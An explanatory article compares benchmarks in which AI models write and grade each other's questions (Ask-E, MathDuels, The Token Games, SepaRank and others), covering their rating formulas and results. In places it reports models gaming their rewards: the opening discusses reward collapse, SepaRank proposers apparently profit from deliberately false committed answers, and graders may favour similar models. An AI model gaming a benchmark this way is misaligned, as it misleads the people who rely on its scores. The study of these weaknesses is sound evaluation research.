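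Ask-E is at least protected against the simplest collapse. If the model answered 0 to everything when cross-checking, most of its questions would count as too hard, because neither boundary solver would match. Those solvers also don't change during training, so they can't learn to produce the result the asker needs. The asker has to find questions on which only one solver matches the cross-check answer. A longer run would better test whether it finds them through mathematics. Pratt and colleagues' 200 steps may have been too few, since the model in Shafayat and colleagues' study was still improving at that point.

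## What do other benchmarks without a prepared answer key measure?

Ask-E is one of several recent benchmarks in which models write the questions, so nobody has to prepare an answer key. What these benchmarks measure depends largely on how they judge success. Some use a program or another model to determine the result, while one accepts the question writer's judgment without checking it.

### MathDuels and its verifier

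In MathDuels, the contest among 19 models, each model supplies an answer with every problem it writes. If any solver gives a different answer, a verifier model receives the problem, the supplied answer, and the solvers' answers with their reasoning. The contest drops the problem if the verifier decides that it doesn't have exactly one well-defined answer. If it does, the verifier picks the answer it considers correct, which replaces the supplied answer for grading.

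This can correct an author's mistake, but only if a solver disagrees with it. If every solver repeats the mistake, the problem never reaches the verifier and they all get credit. The verifier also has to choose from the models' answers. If the models had answered only 30 and 40 to the question about squares on a 5-by-5 grid, the verifier could not have chosen the right answer, 50.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the verifier, and it excluded 11 of the 570 problems. GPT-5.4 was also the contestant with the highest solver rating, which it may have owed partly to making the same mistakes in both roles. To test how much the choice of verifier matters, they repeated the process on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and when both kept it, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They differed on two answers, and each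 model was wrong once. Both mistakes disappeared when each verifier answered three times and took its most common answer.

Unlike the regrading of Ask-E, this comparison counts agreement problem by problem, so changes can't cancel out.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The graded answers form a large table of successes and failures. To turn it into ratings, Xu and colleagues use the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each solver an ability *s* and each problem a difficulty *d*, and assumes that

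chance that the solver is right = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s − d)</sup>)

The chance that a solver solves a problem depends only on the difference between its ability and the problem's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that make the observed results most likely. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the probabilities, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by giving one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, a rating of 1500. They also add a small penalty for extreme difficulties, because otherwise a problem that every solver got right would count as infinitely easy.

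They then scale the ratings so that a 400-point advantage multiplies a solver's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.4's solver rating is 2268, which is 768 points above Grok 4.1 Fast's. On a problem that Grok solves half the time, GPT-5.4's predicted success rate is therefore almost 99%.

If two solvers attempt the same problems and get the same number right, the Rasch model assigns them the same ability, whichever problems they solved. For ranking solvers, its main advantage over plain accuracy is that it adjusts for differences in the problems they attempt. Without that adjustment, the model that wrote the hardest problems would have an unfair advantage, because no model attempts its own problems.

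The problem difficulties also determine the author ratings. If an author's own answer to a problem is wrong, that problem can add no more to the author's rating than the average difficulty of the problems the author answered correctly. This limits what an author can gain by posing problems it can't solve.

A model's final rating is the average of its solver and author ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with 1919, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 1870, because it wrote the hardest problems. The margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain.

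The author ratings also depend on how much help the author models get. In the full procedure, a model writes its own instructions for composing a hard problem, follows them, and then makes the result harder. Xu and colleagues tested this with four strong author models. Solvers got 5.1% of the problems wrong when the authors wrote them directly, 9.5% when the authors followed their own instructions, and 25.0% when they used the full procedure. Even with the full procedure, 39% of the valid problems in the contest were solved by every other model.

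### Puzzles that check their own answers

Each puzzle in The Token Games is a program that checks the answer, so the benchmark doesn't need a separate verifier. An invented puzzle might return "true" for any whole number from 1 to 1,000 whose square ends in 444. The puzzle's author could give 38 as the solution, since 38² is 1,444, but a solver that answered 462 would also be right.

The program first checks the author's own solution. If the program rejects it, the solver gets a point. If the program accepts it but rejects the solver's answer, the author gets the point. If the program accepts both, the round is a draw. A wrong reference answer therefore can't cause anyone else's right answer to count as wrong. Shared errors can't make a wrong answer count as right either, because the program rejects it no matter how many models give it.

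Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels of 14 rounds each for about $2,400. They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the Rasch model's formula with an opponent's rating in place of a problem's difficulty. GPT-5.4 scored 1746 and GPT-5.5 scored 1445, so GPT-5.4's expected score in a duel between them is 85%, counting a draw as half a win. On GPQA, the two are almost level at 92.0% and 93.5%. The duels made up three complete repetitions of the contest, and the rankings from any two repetitions correlated at about 0.95.

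The puzzle authors could see the results of earlier rounds, and their puzzles became harder as a duel went on. The success rates of three outside solvers fell by 0.33 to 0.81 percentage points per turn. This change is small, but it is clear evidence that the puzzle authors adapt.

A high author score doesn't always mean a model reasons better than its opponent. The author may only have hidden a calculation that is hard to undo, as with GPT-5.4's factoring puzzle. Cryptography depends on such calculations. The outside solvers succeeded on only 45% of the puzzles involving cryptography, compared with 94% of those about the digits of numbers. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography.

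The format can cover any subject where a program can check an answer quickly, including much of mathematics, logic and computer science. It doesn't suit history questions, because a program could only compare the solver's answer with a stored one, and the stored answer would rest on the author's claim alone.

### SepaRank rewards predicting the proposer

SepaRank, published in July 2026, relies on the question writer's answer even when it is false. A model called the proposer asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer without showing it to the solvers. Each solver then reports the probability that the proposer has committed to "yes". The proposer's reward depends on the variance of these probabilities.

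The solvers' penalty is the Brier loss, a common way of scoring forecasts. If *p* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 for a committed "yes" and 0 for a "no", then

Brier loss = (p − x)²

A solver that reports 80% loses 0.04 if the committed answer is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". Reporting 50% always costs 0.25.

Suppose the proposer commits to "yes" with probability *q*. The average loss is then

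q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The solver can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero when *p* equals *q*. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses this equation to prove that reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. But in SepaRank, the relevant probability is the probability that the proposer committed to "yes", which may be very different from the probability that "yes" is true.

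For example, the answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" is no, because 91 is 7 × 13. The table shows how a solver with the correct answer should respond to proposers with different tendencies.

| Proposer commits to the true answer | Best probability to give the true answer | Average loss at that probability | Average loss if the solver gives the true answer 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0 | 0 |
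| 87% of the time | 87% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Half the time | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Never | 0% | 0 | 1 |

If the proposer is truthful half the time, a solver that can factor 91 does no better than one that reports 50% for every question. If the proposer is never truthful, the solver needs to know both the right answer and that the proposer always gives a false one. The more often proposers commit to false answers, the more the benchmark tests whether models can predict each other.

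SepaRank tested 11 models in two versions of the game, with ten games per version and 20 rounds per game. In each round, every model proposed one question, and five of the others answered it. In one version, the questions were in ordinary language. In the other, the proposer wrote a short program and committed to an answer, which the solvers had to predict. Running the program could then show whether the proposer's answer was true. A model's score gave equal weight to its results as proposer and as solver.

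In the program version, 87% of the committed answers were true, so working out the right answer was usually a good way to predict the proposer's answer. But proposers earned 2.4 times as much when their committed answer was false. The designers suggest that false commitments may create disagreement between solvers that work through the code and solvers that expect a trick.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the solvers see the committed answer only in the game's history, after they have responded. A false commitment can therefore affect their answers to later questions but not to the current one. Some false answers may also have been honest mistakes. The models ran with as little reasoning as possible, so a proposer could easily have miscalculated what its own program would return. Solvers would tend to disagree about the same difficult programs, and the proposer would earn more.

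Some of the false commitments do look deliberate. GPT-5.5 had the best score and was the least truthful proposer. It alternated between true and false answers to the same kind of question. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the true answer 97.5% of the time and wrote explanatory comments in 92% of its programs. It ranked lower than the designers expected, mainly because of its results as a proposer. Helpful comments make it easier for solvers to agree, which reduces the proposer's reward.

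The designers also ran a test in which models could reason at length and see who had asked each question. One proposer had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max decided that this proposer was unpredictable and reported 50% to limit its loss to 0.25. Another proposer had asked whether the year was 2025 and whether it was 2026, and had committed to "yes" both times. Kimi K2.7 concluded that it should report 100% for "yes" whatever the actual date.

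Asking for probabilities has one advantage over Ask-E's grading. If a question depends on a coin flip, sensible solvers all report 50%, and the proposer earns nothing. This works only if the solvers recognize their uncertainty. GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side of 50% for 40% of the questions and was often confident, so its average loss was 0.388, worse than if it had reported 50% every time. A proposer can still gain by asking questions that separate overconfident solvers from cautious ones.

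### Answers that survive criticism

Another approach is to accept an answer unless someone can show what is wrong with it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics with eight models in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. The approach relies on checking individual alleged mistakes, which is often much easier than checking a whole solution. A person who couldn't follow a long proof might still be able to confirm that a counterexample refutes one of its steps.

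The model that writes a question must first answer it, and every other model may criticize the question or the answer. A criticism must identify a specific fault. If even one is upheld, the contest drops the question. The other models then answer the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question either accepts or criticizes each answer. Models not involved in a dispute judge it, and if they are not unanimous, a person decides whether that criticism is correct.

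The models wrote 352 questions. The human adjudicators, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours on the disputes. The models' ratings for answering questions correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results in three mathematics competitions.

Marro and colleagues also had each model, including weak ones such as GPT-3.5, replace the human adjudicators. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with those based on human decisions. Using GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, they estimated that the models' answers were right 16% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, while their criticisms agreed with GPT-5.4 in 88% to 96% of cases. This supports the idea that a grader can judge specific claims about work it couldn't have produced.

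This method misses mistakes that nobody points out. After a question is admitted, only the model that wrote it criticizes the other models' answers, so a wrong answer to one of GPT-3.5's questions counts as correct unless GPT-3.5 finds the error. A question writer's rating therefore reflects both how hard its questions are and how well it finds mistakes. When an answer is counted as correct, the result alone doesn't show whether the question was easy or the writer missed a mistake.

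To estimate how many mistakes went unnoticed, Marro and colleagues looked for contradictions between answers that had survived. GPT-5.4 judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question were incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs should be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but no more than 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They suggest that fewer mistakes will go unnoticed as models improve. That may be true, but this method misses cases where both models make the same mistake, so the real error rate could be higher.

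### Contestants as graders

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *League of LLMs*, had eight models grade each other. Each model in turn wrote a question with a reference answer, and the other seven answered the question. Every model then graded all the answers except its own, and could see the reference answer while grading.

In mathematics, the graders ranked the answers, giving six points to the best and none to the worst. In programming, they gave marks out of 100 for qualities such as correctness, efficiency and readability. Ranking makes it easier to compare strict and lenient graders, but the best answer receives six points even if all seven are wrong.

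Guo and colleagues report a consistency of 70.7% for the top half of the mathematics ranking and describe the ranking as highly stable. If this figure is the average overlap between two lists of the top four models, random lists would overlap by 50% on average, so 70.7% is only moderate agreement. The mathematics ranking correlated at 0.71 to 0.74 with the established rankings, while the programming ranking correlated at 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

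Guo and colleagues also had the models grade without the reference answers. The rankings stayed largely the same, which suggests that the graders did not depend heavily on the reference. This result doesn't show what would happen with a wrong reference, which could mislead all the graders in the same direction. The human annotators who checked the questions found no faulty ones.

It can be hard to judge a question by its appearance, and one of the mathematics questions needed much less advanced mathematics than it seemed to. Guo and colleagues present it as professional-level work, and it separated the models, most of which got it wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro defined a sequence that is 1 when the sum of a number's digits in base 3 is even and −1 when it is odd, then asked about an infinite series built from this sequence. Every power of 3 is odd, so the digit sum is even exactly when the number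 itself is even. The sequence therefore alternates between −1 and 1, and the answer, −1/2, follows from a well-known result.

Models may also favour answers that resemble their own. In programming, OpenAI's three models gave each other an average of 79.94 points and other companies' models 70.94. Most of this 9-point gap is probably because the OpenAI models gave better answers. Based on the published averages, graders from other companies also scored them about 7 points higher than the rest, so favouritism could explain only about 2 points.

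### Different targets, similar rankings

All of these benchmarks rank models similarly to conventional tests. SepaRank reports the highest correlation, 0.94 with an average of other benchmarks, even though it rewards models for predicting and dividing each other. Stronger models tend to do better at most tasks, so a high correlation is weak evidence about which ability a benchmark measures.

The Token Games scores models on both writing and solving puzzles, which may draw on somewhat different abilities. Success at solving puzzles had a correlation of 0.80 with both ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing software. Success at writing puzzles had a correlation of 0.90 with ARC-AGI but only 0.57 with SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are uncertain because they are based on only about a dozen models.

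The table compares the designs with Ask-E. For Ask-E, the reference answer is the cross-check solver's.

| Design | What settles the result | Subjects it can cover | Effect of a wrong reference answer | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDuels | The author's answer, or the verifier's choice if a solver disagrees | Mathematics with one short answer | The verifier may correct it, but only if a solver disagrees | Solving problems and writing hard ones |
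| The Token Games | Running the puzzle's program | Anything a program can check quickly | The author loses the round | Solving puzzles and writing ones that only the author can solve |
| SepaRank | The proposer's committed answer | Any yes-or-no question | Solvers have to predict the wrong answer | Predicting the proposer and dividing the solvers |
| Critique-based grading | Whether a criticism holds up | Subjects where people can check a specific mistake | The contest drops the question if a critic exposes the error | Giving answers that survive criticism, writing hard questions and finding mistakes |
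| League of LLMs | Grades from the other contestants | Potentially any, but tested only in mathematics and programming | It may mislead all the graders | Giving answers that other models rate highly |
| Ask-E | Whether exactly one boundary solver matches the cross-check answer | Questions with one short answer, but tested only in mathematics | It can hide a true split or create a false one | Writing questions that split a particular pair of solvers |
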